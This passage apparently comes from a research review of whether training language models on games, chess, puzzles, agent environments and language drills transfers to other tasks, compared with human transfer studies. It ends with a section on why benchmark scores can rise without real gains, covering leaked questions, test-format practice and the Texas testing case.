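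Training on a second environment did not reliably improve performance in the remaining three. A model trained on TextCraft scored 38.3% on WebShop, but one trained on TextCraft and then BabyAI scored only 23.0%. Models trained on WebShop and then another environment gained 10 to 16 points on TextCraft, compared with 7 after WebShop alone, but they had also had more training. When the researchers trained a model on a mix of all five environments, it did well in all of them, but there was no unfamiliar environment left to test.

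#### Visual puzzles

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, built 179 environments that present tasks as images. For each of six categories of puzzle, they trained a model on all but two of the environments and then tested it on the reserved environments from every category. They conclude that broad categories transfer widely while narrow ones can do harm. Their measure of breadth is

B = Σ max(0, change in score on each category)

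This formula counts every loss as zero. It also includes the gain in the category the model practised, which isn't transfer. The last column below removes both problems. It adds up the gains and losses on the other five categories, using the published changes:

| Trained category | Training environments | Published formula | Net change on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 19 | 28.7 | 27.8 |
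| Graphs | 21 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Puzzles | 21 | 28.6 | 21.4 |
| Logic | 15 | 27.2 | 18.1 |
| Cognition | 8 | 33.1 | 16.4 |
| Geometry | 6 | 17.1 | 5.7 |

Cognition, which covers tasks such as mental rotation, falls from first place to fifth. The new ranking is also somewhat unfair to cognition, because almost any training raised scores on the cognition tests, and those tests are left out of the total only for the model trained on cognition. On the four categories that neither the cognition model nor the algorithmic model had practised, cognition training brought a total gain of 14.2 points and algorithmic training 12.3. Geometry, however, comes last in every such comparison.

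The categories with more training environments tended to transfer more, as the breadth view predicts. But there are only six categories, and they differ in subject as well as size. Meng and colleagues did not vary the number of environments within a category, which would have been a much better test.

#### Negotiation

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a small model separately on each of six negotiation tasks: two games of dividing up goods, a job interview, scheduling a meeting, and two kinds of haggling over a price (Craigslist and Marketplace). On a scale from 0 to 1, training raised scores by an average of 0.230 on the practised task and 0.004 on the other five.

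Even this tiny average depends on a single pair of tasks. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score by 0.317, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score by 0.184. Without those two results, the average effect on other tasks is −0.013. Training on meeting scheduling did the most harm, lowering scores on other tasks by 0.060 on average and the job interview score by 0.168. Hua and colleagues repeated the tests and found standard deviations of mostly 0.01 to 0.03, so test noise does not explain the large effects, though another training run might give different results.

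When the researchers trained one model on all six tasks in turn, its average score was 0.627 if they used the transfer results to choose the order, about 0.58 in a random order and 0.562 in an order chosen to be bad. In the best sequence, the scheduling score was 0.62 after practice at scheduling and rose to 0.76 while the model practised the two games about dividing goods, a benefit that the separate runs gave little sign of. This shows that varied training can help with a task the model has already practised, but not that the model could handle a seventh kind of negotiation.

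### Three families of problem against fifty-one programs

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer at several distances in a more elaborate experiment, run by a different group from the one that trained the chess models. The researchers took mathematical problems that a computer could solve and turned each one into a simulated job. In one job, the model stocks a warehouse. It has to use tools to find out the demand for each product and then place orders, and stock that it buys early takes up space later. A score of 1 matches the best possible result, and 0 matches a simple default plan.

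They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 2,200 of these environments from three families (stock control, delivery routes and bargaining) and tested it on new environments from those families and eight others. Because the groups had different starting scores, the last column gives the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closed, averaged over the families in the group:

| Test families | Average gain | Share of the gap closed |
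|---|---|---|
| The three trained families | +0.56 | 74% |
| Three other planning problems with a shared budget | +0.63 | 73% |
| Two problems with a different kind of decision | +0.24 | 37% |
| Three problems that limit how much the model may find out | +0.16 | 28% |

The gains were as large on the closest unfamiliar problems as on the trained ones, then dropped by about half or more on more distant ones. The third row is an average of two very different results. The model gained 0.42 at deciding when to stop looking through a series of options, but only 0.07 at choosing which options to pay to inspect. Nobody could score perfectly on either task without knowing the outcomes in advance.

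The base model could already do most of the mathematics. It scored 0.96 when Shen and colleagues wrote out five types of problem in full, but 0.20 when it had to work through the tools, and only 0.23 when it was also given all the numbers. Training raised its score with the tools to 0.82. Much of what it learned was therefore how to plan over time and act on what it found. However, all eleven problem families came from the same generator, so even in the unfamiliar ones the model received information and submitted decisions in a similar way.

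Performance also improved on benchmarks that the generator did not produce. The score on ten tests of tool use rose from 61.3 to 64.1, and the quality score for travel plans rose from 0.700 to 0.794. In a simulated online business, the average balance after a year rose from 54,294 to 182,844. The last result comes from only five runs per model, on a benchmark that several of the same researchers had built.

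Shen and colleagues trained a comparison model on other agent tasks, which most of these studies lack. It trained for the same number of steps as the main model, on 2,200 tasks from 51 programs made by a different generator, EnvScaler. Its travel planning improved less than the main model's, to 0.753. Its tool-use score fell to 58.6, and its business ended the year with 52,661, no better than the base model's.

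Three families of task transferred further than 51 programs, which is evidence against simply counting kinds of task. But the two sets also differed in length, difficulty and the quality of their graders, and the researchers had designed the three families themselves. It's also unclear how to count, because the three families used stories from 28 subject areas, so counting them as three may understate their variety. A thousand programs that all have the model look up a record and change it might provide less useful variety than ten that require different plans.

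The number of training examples is no better a guide to transfer. In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on 2,954 tasks, starting with single services and moving on to tasks that link several, such as booking a restaurant to fit a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. The 8B model's score rose from 1.7% to 10.8% on a benchmark of constrained shopping and from 14.4% to 23.6% on one of general assistant work. Toucan-7B, trained on 119,300 examples, scored 3.3% and 21.5%. A model trained on 3,000 Agent-World tasks scored 9.2% and 20.5%, almost as well as the CrossEnv model, so linking services may have added little. The models also differed in training method, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the tasks.

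### Work habits as the carrier of transfer

Where practice did help with distant tasks, the most likely explanation is that the practiced and distant tasks benefit from the same way of working. Ritchie and colleagues describe four abilities that improved in both office and software work: choosing a sensible next goal, keeping track of what the model has found out, sticking to the original requirements, and checking the result.

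One office task called for a timetable of second-year courses only. The base model correctly ruled out STAT1010, a first-year course. Later, while fixing a semester with too many courses, it added STAT1010 and wrote that every course met the rule. A software task required a program to preserve certain characters. The base model got this right at first, but changed the program back after encountering an old test that required the previous behaviour. In both cases the base model violated the main requirement while fixing a smaller problem, and the trained model did not.

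Such examples are persuasive but easy to find, because the researchers looked only at tasks that the base model had failed and the trained model had passed. A fair comparison would include the tasks on which the trained model did worse. Better evidence comes from simple counts over all 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro:

| Measure | Base model | After office training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that included a formal software test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
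| Attempts in which the model kept editing after a test passed | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Retrieved information that repeated something already read | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines of code added | 415.5 | 111.7 |

The office tasks did not teach the model to use software tests, yet it ran them in almost twice as many attempts. This looks like a general habit of checking, applied in a new way in a new setting. But the model could have picked up this habit from Kimi K2.6 rather than from RL. The counts also don't show that more testing caused more success.

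A small improvement in care could raise scores a lot. In the Kimi K2.7 Code experiment, half of the base model's failed attempts at DeepSWE passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On one task with 20 requirements, the base model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. Because the benchmark gives no partial credit, it failed the whole task. The trained model wrote almost the same program but put the functions in the right place, and it passed. The training reward had directly penalized missing requirements and broken features, so it isn't surprising that the model became more careful about them.

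Other studies give less support to the idea that these habits are general. Xi and colleagues used another language model to classify their trained agents' mistakes. In every environment, more than 10% of the errors involved an agent being too sure of its first idea and not checking it. They don't give this figure for the base models, so training may have reduced the problem. But the trained agents clearly did not check their ideas reliably. Their models were also much smaller than those in the Surge AI experiments.

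Some habits help only with certain tasks. After Craigslist training, the negotiation model opened below its target price in 78% of its games as a buyer, up from 3%. Opening low helps in other price negotiations but not in scheduling a meeting, which matches the pattern of transfer. In the simulated jobs, the trained model learned to find out everything relevant before acting. On one task, the base model examined four of eight items before starting, while the trained model examined all eight. That habit would help less in the families that limit how much the model can find out, and the gains there were smaller.

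Thorndike would have called these habits identical elements. Like his theory, this account can be tested only if a researcher first names the shared habit and predicts which tasks will benefit.

A simple first test would be to instruct the base model to list the requirements, run the tests and reread the request before finishing. If this recovered most of the 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro, training would mainly have taught the model to do by default what it could already do when asked. If the base model followed the instructions and still failed, training must have improved something else, such as its judgement about what to check.

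### Varying the number of kinds

None of these experiments varied only the number of kinds of task, so the main disagreement about breadth remains open. An experiment that did would need a large pool of environments, perhaps 300 kinds, with 50 kept for testing. The researchers would train copies of one model on 4,000 tasks each, drawn from 1, 4, 16, 64 or 250 kinds, with the same number of attempts and steps for every copy.

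The researchers would have to choose the kinds of task at random, several times for each number of kinds, because one unlucky choice such as BabyAI could otherwise decide the result. They would also have to match the tasks for length and difficulty, which the comparison with EnvScaler did not do. The test environments should come from different makers and use different tools, so that the model couldn't do well just by learning one generator's conventions. The tests should also include some unscored work.

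If scores on kinds of task not closely related to any in training stayed nearly flat as training became more varied, that would favour the view that each skill needs its own training. If they rose and then levelled off, that would suggest that training selects existing abilities. If they kept rising from 64 kinds of training task to 250, on tasks that the base model almost never solved, that would be the best evidence yet for Amodei's view.

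## The same exercises given to people and to models

Psychologists have trained people, and AI researchers have trained models, on some of the same exercises, including chess, video games, abstract puzzles and language drills. The results are hard to compare because people and models start with different abilities, take different tests and are compared with different kinds of control groups. The best human trials gave a control group an equal amount of practice at something else, but most of the model experiments had no such control.

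### Chess

Chess lessons had no effect on mathematics, reading or science in the large English trial. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) taught chess to Qwen3-8B, a small model that had played worse than a program choosing moves at random. They first used SFT on conversations about chess, then SFT on reasoning from games between models. They then used RL, with Stockfish, a strong chess program, scoring the model's moves.

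The model did learn some chess. Its rating rose from 1335 to 1776, and it solved 10.5% of a set of chess puzzles, up from 1.4%. (Maia-1100, a program built to play like a human amateur, had a rating of 2220 and solved 74.6%.) Liu and colleagues then gave several versions of the model other tests, including CruxEval, which asks what a short program does, and DROP, which asks questions about a passage. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

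| Training | Zebra puzzles | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | CruxEval | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 73.3 | 85.2 |
| Chess SFT | 30.4 | 15.4 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 82.8 |
| Chess SFT, then chess RL | 48.0 | 19.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| Chess SFT, then mathematics RL | 42.4 | 19.7 | 25.2 | 73.3 | 84.1 |
| Mathematics RL | 28.0 | 21.3 | 25.2 | 77.5 | 85.5 |

The full chess training helped with mathematics, programming and reading about as little as it did for the English pupils. The gain on the AIME was a fifth of a problem out of 30. The paper lists programming among the improvements, but the LiveCodeBench score was the same before and after training. Adding chess to a training mixture of mathematics and code raised that score from 28.2% to 30.5%, but the published scores are consistent with a test of 131 problems, so the difference is only three problems.

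The zebra puzzles are the exception. The chess-trained model's score on them nearly doubled overall, and on medium-sized puzzles it rose from 12.1% to 55.4%. The English trial used national school tests, so it can't show whether chess helps children with puzzles like these.

Chess itself may not explain the gain. The copy that practised mathematics after the chess SFT reached 42.4%, so RL without any chess produced about two thirds as much improvement as chess RL. Mathematics RL alone raised the score only to 28.0%, which suggests that the chess SFT made later training more effective. It may have done this by training the model to write out its reasoning, since Liu and colleagues ran these tests with Qwen's long-reasoning mode switched off. On one puzzle, the untrained model went through the clues once and broke two of them. The chess-trained model worked in six steps, found a contradiction,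 went back, and checked its answer against every clue.

Two controls would test this explanation. One is the untrained model with its long-reasoning mode switched on, and the other is a copy that gets the same amount of SFT on reasoning about something other than chess.

### Sokoban and Tetris

In people, far transfer from cognitive training, including video games, shrank to about zero once researchers used active controls and corrected for selective publication. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) describes a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy of the model practised Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares, and another practised a simplified Tetris. Both then took other tests, with these scores in per cent:

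| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, two kinds of piece | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, in two-dimensional symbols | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

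Neither game helped with mathematics, where the model already scored close to 90%, and both lowered the score on database queries. The most informative result comes from Blocksworld, which involves planning how to restack blocks. Sokoban practice more than tripled the score when the blocks' positions were shown in symbols, but had no effect when they were described in words. The model probably became better at reading boards rather than at planning, since better planning should have raised both scores.

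*Lmgame Bench*, a set of slides by Hu, Huo and colleagues about the same project, describes a control in which another copy of the model practised GSM8K instead of a game. That copy improved at both GSM8K and Tetris. RL on any task may therefore produce some of the apparent transfer between games. The slides list an improvement in Blocksworld only after game practice, so that gain seems to depend on the games. They also report that telling the model to write its thoughts in a set format changed its scores a good deal before any training, but the game-trained copies still did better on two-dimensional Blocksworld with or without that format.

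### Models that play against themselves

Self-play has produced much larger gains. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL* (a different group from the chess researchers), had models play tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. The reward depended only on who won. For comparison, other copies imitated 25,000 games by a larger model. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics:

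| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A gain of ten points in subjects the model never practised is far more than any human trial of games has found. But only base models made large gains. The last two models in the table had already learned to answer questions, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. We would expect this pattern if the games mostly taught base models to work through a problem and finish with an answer.

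The results on the games fit this explanation. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of the time and the model trained on three of the games won 59.5%. An instruct model, which had no game training in the experiment, won 57.6%, so ordinary post-training had improved its play almost as much as training on the games did.

Liu and colleagues argue that random rewards cannot explain the gains, because a copy of the model trained against an opponent that moved at random collapsed. That copy is a poor control for random rewards, since its rewards still depended partly on how it played. A better control would keep the self-play but decide the winner by coin toss. All their other comparison groups also practised games, so these comparisons cannot show what the same amount of RL on something other than games would have done.

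They also looked for habits that carried over from games to mathematics. When another model checked output from late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% of the games and 28% of the mathematics solutions. In one printed example, a habit carried over badly. The trained model had to average a product over all the orderings of six numbers, and it multiplied the separate averages. That works for independent dice rolls, but in an ordering, a number used in one place can't appear in another.

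#### A partial replication

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran the SPIRAL code on Qwen3-4B-Base. They confirmed the gain on Minerva, a set of technical problems, where the score rose from about 24% to 42.3%. On AMC-23, a school contest, the score had risen from 42.4% to 61.6% in the original experiment but fell from 50% to 45% in the rerun. That fall is only two problems out of 40, so the lack of a gain matters more. However, Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival method and stood to benefit from a weak result for SPIRAL.

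Their method changes what the model learns from each game. Put simply, the update depends on

game result × generality + 0.2 × development

where GPT-4 scores how general the model's reasoning was, from 0 to 1, and how well it developed from turn to turn, from −1 to 1. A win based on "the opponent bet, so I should fold" might count for nothing, while a win based on listing the cases and calculating the value of each would count in full. With this method the AMC-23 score rose to 60%. But GPT-4 is now acting as a teacher of good reasoning, so the result no longer shows what games alone can do.

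Feng and colleagues also used this method to train a separate model on each game. On HumanEval, the simple programming exercises, the tic-tac-toe model scored 78.5%, the poker model 77.3% and the negotiation model 78.2%, compared with about 68% for the base model. Because the games are so different, the models probably improved by learning something common to all three training runs, such as reasoning in steps or giving an answer in the required form, rather than by learning the same lesson about programming from each game.

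Practice at games may transfer more directly to mathematics when both involve images. Hu and colleagues mention *Play to Generalize* (2025), in which a model that reads images improved at geometry and at mathematics problems with pictures after practising visual games. These problems have more in common with visual games than algebra does, because they also require the model to work out where things are.

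### Abstract puzzles

The puzzles in ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, resemble the matrix tests that researchers use to judge brain training. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. In the BBC's experiment, people who practised reasoning tasks improved at them but did no better than the control group on a separate reasoning test.

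Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, used programs that can generate any number of puzzles from one rule. One program, for example, joins separate coloured bars into a stack, with different bars each time. The researchers trained three small models by SFT and tested them on new puzzles from the trained families, on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, and on grids of a different size. The scores are in per cent:

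| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen1.5-MoE | T5Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzles from trained families | 54.4 | 32.8 | 21.1 |
| ARC-AGI | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.0 |
| Trained on small grids, tested on small | 68.5 | 53.1 | 64.4 |
| Trained on small grids, tested on large | 24.3 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| Trained on large grids, tested on large | 65.0 | 42.4 | 33.9 |
| Trained on large grids, tested on small | 51.4 | 36.4 | 45.0 |

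ARC-AGI puzzles are harder than the generated ones, so the drop from 54.4% to 3.5% doesn't show that nothing transferred. Nishat and colleagues don't compare these scores with those of the untrained models, so even the 3.5% could include some gain. But 3.5% is the best of several scores from different points in training, the lowest of which was 0.25%.

Changing the grid size is a fairer test because the rules stay the same. A model that learned a rule on small grids often failed to apply it to large ones, much as the market children in India could not do familiar sums in the form used at school. Training on large grids carried over better. Large grids take more text to write out, so a model trained on small grids also has to handle unusually long inputs when tested on large ones.

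In the same experiment, training Qwen3-1.7B on 193 puzzle families instead of 60 raised its score from 39.3% to 51.6% on 50 families that every version had practised. But the larger set also contained more than three times as many puzzles, so the gain could come from more practice rather than more variety. The experiment used only SFT, which usually transfers less well than RL, and had no control group trained on anything else.

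In a hobby experiment, *Let’s teach an LLM to play a game* (Brand, 2026), RL did not remove this sensitivity to small changes. Brand trained phi-1.5, a very small model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi, always with the second peg as the goal. The model learned to solve two-ring puzzles, which it had not practised, but made no progress on puzzles with six or seven rings. When the goal was the first peg, it did much worse than before training, although some versions improved a lot when the goal was the third. Anyone who understands the puzzle knows that the pegs are interchangeable, and moving the goal is a far smaller change than turning the rings into monsters with crystal globes.

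### Drills during pretraining

In all the experiments so far, the exercise came after pretraining. Defenders of Latin and geometry, however, wanted pupils to study these subjects early so that they would learn everything afterwards more easily. An early exercise could likewise make later learning easier for a model, even if it brought no benefit at first.

In *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026) turned ordinary text into 14 kinds of exercise, such as correcting typing errors, putting shuffled sentences back in order and filling in a missing passage. They trained models from scratch on a mixture of text and exercises, and trained control models on text alone for the same 100 billion tokens. This is the cleanest control in any of these comparisons, because the exercises replaced ordinary text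 instead of adding to the training.

The researchers did this with models of two sizes. The exercises came from extra documents in one version of the experiment, and from documents already in the model's training data in the other. The main test, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an almost identical ungrammatical one.

| Model and source of exercises | Grammar (BLiMP), text only | Grammar, with exercises | Change on matrix puzzles, in points |
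|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million parameters, extra documents | 78.6 | 80.2 | +5.4 |
| 500 million parameters, same documents | 78.1 | 80.9 | +0.8 |
| 1 billion parameters, extra documents | 79.0 | 80.8 | +3.0 |
| 1 billion parameters, same documents | 78.9 | 81.2 | −2.4 |

The exercises improved grammar in all four cases, and the advantage was visible after the first 5 billion tokens. On 11 tests of reading, common sense and prediction, the change in average score ranged from almost zero to a loss of 1.4 points. Scores on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, rose in all four cases but stayed below 28%, where random guessing would score 25%.

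The matrix puzzles are the same kind of test that seemed to show a benefit from n-back training in 2008. Yamaguchi and colleagues emphasize the gains of 5.4 and 3.0 points, but the average gain across all four cases is only 1.7 points, and one model got worse. That is too little evidence to show that language drills improve abstract reasoning, but it justifies repeating the experiment with several models in each group.

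The overall pattern resembles the results for Latin, which helped pupils with English words but added little to their intelligence scores.

#### Exercise that comes first

Yamaguchi and colleagues mixed the exercises with ordinary text, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen if the exercises came first. To test the hope behind geometry lessons, researchers would train a model on something formal, such as computer code or an artificial language of nested brackets, before training it on ordinary text. In a string such as ( [ ] ), the model has to keep track of which bracket is still open. Similarly, in the English sentence "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer "cabinet".

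The control would need the same total amount of training. Suppose one model reads 5 billion tokens of brackets and then 95 billion of English, while another reads 100 billion of English. If the first model predicts English better at the end, the brackets helped more than the English they replaced. If the two models predict it equally well, the brackets helped about as much. Comparing the models immediately after the brackets would miss any benefit, since the first model would not yet have read any English.

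Two experiments on post-training suggest that the order of training can matter. Pang and colleagues' models learned logic better after RL on mathematics. Similarly, the chess SFT raised the zebra score by only 4.5 points, but mathematics RL then added another 12, compared with 2.1 for a model without the chess stage. Neither experiment gave the comparison model an equal amount of early training on another subject, so both effects could come from extra training of any kind.

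### Where people and models agree

The pairs compare as follows:

| Exercise | Far transfer in people | Far transfer in models | Did a control group of models practise something else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | None to school subjects | Little or none to mathematics, programming and reading; a large gain on zebra puzzles | Yes, mathematics, but without the SFT stages |
| Video and board games | About zero with active controls | Large for base models, small for models that could already answer questions | Mathematics for the Sokoban and Tetris study; only other games for self-play |
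| Abstract puzzles | None to a separate reasoning test | Very low scores on ARC-AGI, but no untrained model for comparison | No |
| Language drills | Latin helped with English words but hardly with intelligence scores | Better grammar; general scores flat or lower | Yes, ordinary text |

The results for people and models agree well on whether chess training helps with school subjects, and on language drills overall. They also seem to agree on abstract puzzles, but the evidence from models is weak. They differ most clearly on games. Much of that difference probably comes from the choice of starting model, since a base model often doesn't know how to take a test, while even a child in a chess trial does.

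None of these studies gave people and models the same exercise, the same tests and equivalent control groups. Sala and Gobet's experiment with Italian schoolchildren, which compared chess with checkers and ordinary lessons, would be easy to adapt. Researchers could train copies of a model on chess, on checkers or on more of its usual material, with the same number of attempts and updates for each, and then give them the same mathematical problems as the children. They would run the experiment with both a base model and a model that already answers questions well, and train several copies in each group.

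People and models improve at different rates, so the researchers should also measure how much direct practice at mathematics raises each one's score on the same problems. If direct practice adds 20 points and chess adds 2, the transfer is a tenth of the direct gain, whether the learner is a child or a model. If chess and checkers helped the base model equally and did nothing for the other model, the base model's gain would come from learning to answer questions. If chess helped both models more than checkers did but did nothing for the children, that would be a real difference between people and models.

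## When a higher score does not mean a better model

Developers usually introduce a new model with a list of benchmarks on which it beats the previous one. These lists are not controlled experiments, and scores can rise for several reasons besides greater ability. Schools have had the same problem for decades because governments judge them by their pupils' test scores.

### Rising scores in Texas

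In the 1990s, Texas tested its pupils every year in reading and mathematics. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so much that people called it a "Texas miracle".

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with Texas pupils' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test with no consequences for pupils or schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on ethnic group. On the national test, they rose by only 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Scores also rose in the rest of the country, and only white pupils in Texas gained more than their counterparts elsewhere, by just 0.08.

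Klein and colleagues thought the most likely cause was practice for the state test, though they were not certain. Texas published the questions each year, and the next year's test used the same types of question, terms and graphics. Some schools hired outside contractors to coach their pupils. If this explanation is right, much of what the pupils learned was of little use on another reading test.

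Fourth-grade mathematics was a partial exception. Scores on the national test rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, clearly more than in the rest of the country, so some of the improvement seems to have been real. Scores on the state test still rose much more. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how another team at RAND, the research organization where Klein worked, had just celebrated Texas's progress on the national test. That team compared Texas with other states, while Klein's team also compared the two tests.

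Klein and colleagues gave about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools several tests other than the state's own. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average on the state mathematics test had almost no correlation (0.02) with its average on the researchers' mathematics test, while its correlation with the school's average on the state reading test was 0.85. We would expect this if schools differed mainly in how much they prepared for the state tests, although 20 schools from one part of Texas can't represent the whole state.

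Pupils may learn more mathematics without getting better at reasoning in general. In *Cognitive Skills, Student Achievement Tests, and Schools*, Finn and colleagues (2014) studied 1,367 eighth graders in Boston. After allowing for pupils' earlier scores, they found that achievement varied widely between schools, but working memory, speed and fluid reasoning hardly did. At some charter schools that admitted pupils by lottery, applicants who won a place did better in mathematics than those who didn't, but no better on the cognitive tests. Coaching could explain part of their gain, but they may also have learned more mathematics without getting better at abstract puzzles.

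### Leaked questions

A model can answer a question correctly because the answer was in its training data, a problem called contamination. Benchmarks made from public material are particularly at risk. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software, and their fixes are public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test of whether three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized benchmark tasks. GPT-5 had 15 turns per question to elicit memorized material from them. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or details of the problem's wording. Google's model produced the exact change to a line of code when given only the task's identification number.

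OpenAI also had programmers review 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one, the tests required a specific function name that was not in the problem description, so many correct solutions failed.

These flaws lower the scores of capable models, and leaks can raise those scores again. One problem required a setting called `edit_only`, but its description didn't make this clear. GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's release notes while working on the problem. This problem was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had considered them almost impossible.

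The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. When OpenAI published the review, the best score was 80.9%, so there was little room left for progress that didn't involve memory or lucky guesses. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. (The Surge AI experiments on office work and coding also used SWE-Bench Pro.)

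Developers can check their own training tasks for leaked test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The check covers only tasks added after pretraining, so the base model may already have seen the test questions. It also does not rule out training targeted at the benchmarks.

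### Practice at the kind of test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much practice at similar questions raises scores. They compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To separate the effect of a model's date from the amount of computing power used in pretraining, they fitted this equation:

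accuracy = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is computing power, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and a is the rate of improvement after that point. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

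The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, either on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on both benchmarks. The older models gained much more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

Another experiment suggests that leaked questions were not the main reason newer models scored higher. On two other benchmarks, the researchers first counted a model's answer as the one to which it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D, newer models had a large lead. A model that had memorized the answers should have done well both ways, so the newer models had probably become better at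 answering multiple-choice questions.

The GSM8K result is less damning. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches more than a format, and the older models may have learned some real mathematics. If so, the newer models' lead was also real, but it came from practising that kind of problem rather than from a better general way of learning.

Researchers can make comparisons fairer by giving all models some practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a way to do this without a separate set of training questions. The model first gets RL on a single example, to teach it the form of the task. It then gets RL on the benchmark's questions without the correct answers, and is rewarded for giving its own most common answer. After this practice, a base model nearly matched models that had already been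 trained with SFT or RL.

Suppose a base model scores 40 and a trained model scores 60. After both are trained on the form of the test, they score 58 and 62, so only 4 of the original 20 points reflect a lasting difference. The other 16 points were a real improvement for anyone using the model without further training, but they are weak evidence of better reasoning. Answer format accounted for a similar part of the apparent transfer from mathematics to planning.

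### Training on the test itself

The usual protection against memorization is to train on one set of questions and test on another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model would gain from breaking this rule. They trained some copies of a model with RL on a benchmark's training questions and others on the test questions themselves, then gave both the test. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores in per cent were:

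| Benchmark | Before RL | After RL on training questions | After RL on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |

Seeing the test in advance made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues express the difference as

gap = (score after training on the test − score after training on other questions) / score after training on the test

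For GSM8K, the gap is (91.87 − 91.72) / 91.87, or 0.16%. With SFT it could be much larger. After SFT on the test questions, the same model scored 64.2% on MATH, compared with 42.0% after SFT on worked solutions to the training questions, a gap of 35%. (Both scores were lower than before training.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that a separate set of test questions no longer shows whether an RL-trained model generalizes, because a model trained on the test questions scores no better on them than one that wasn't. A more favourable explanation of this result is that what the model learned carried over completely to new questions of the same kind. In this kind of RL, the only feedback is whether the answer was right, which makes memorizing answers hard. After several passes through the MATH test, the model still got 26% of it wrong, so it evidently learned something other than the answers.

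Gains from training can shrink as test problems become less similar to the training set. Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, ordered by how much their meaning differed from the training set. From the nearest group to the farthest, the 7B model's score changed by 7.25, 6.5, 5, 1.25 and −2.5 points, and the 3B model's by 2.25, 1.25, 0, −1 and −3.75. The decline appears in both models and fits the rest of the evidence on mathematics. The losses on the most distant problems are less certain, because the 7B model's 2.5-point loss is only two problems out of 80.

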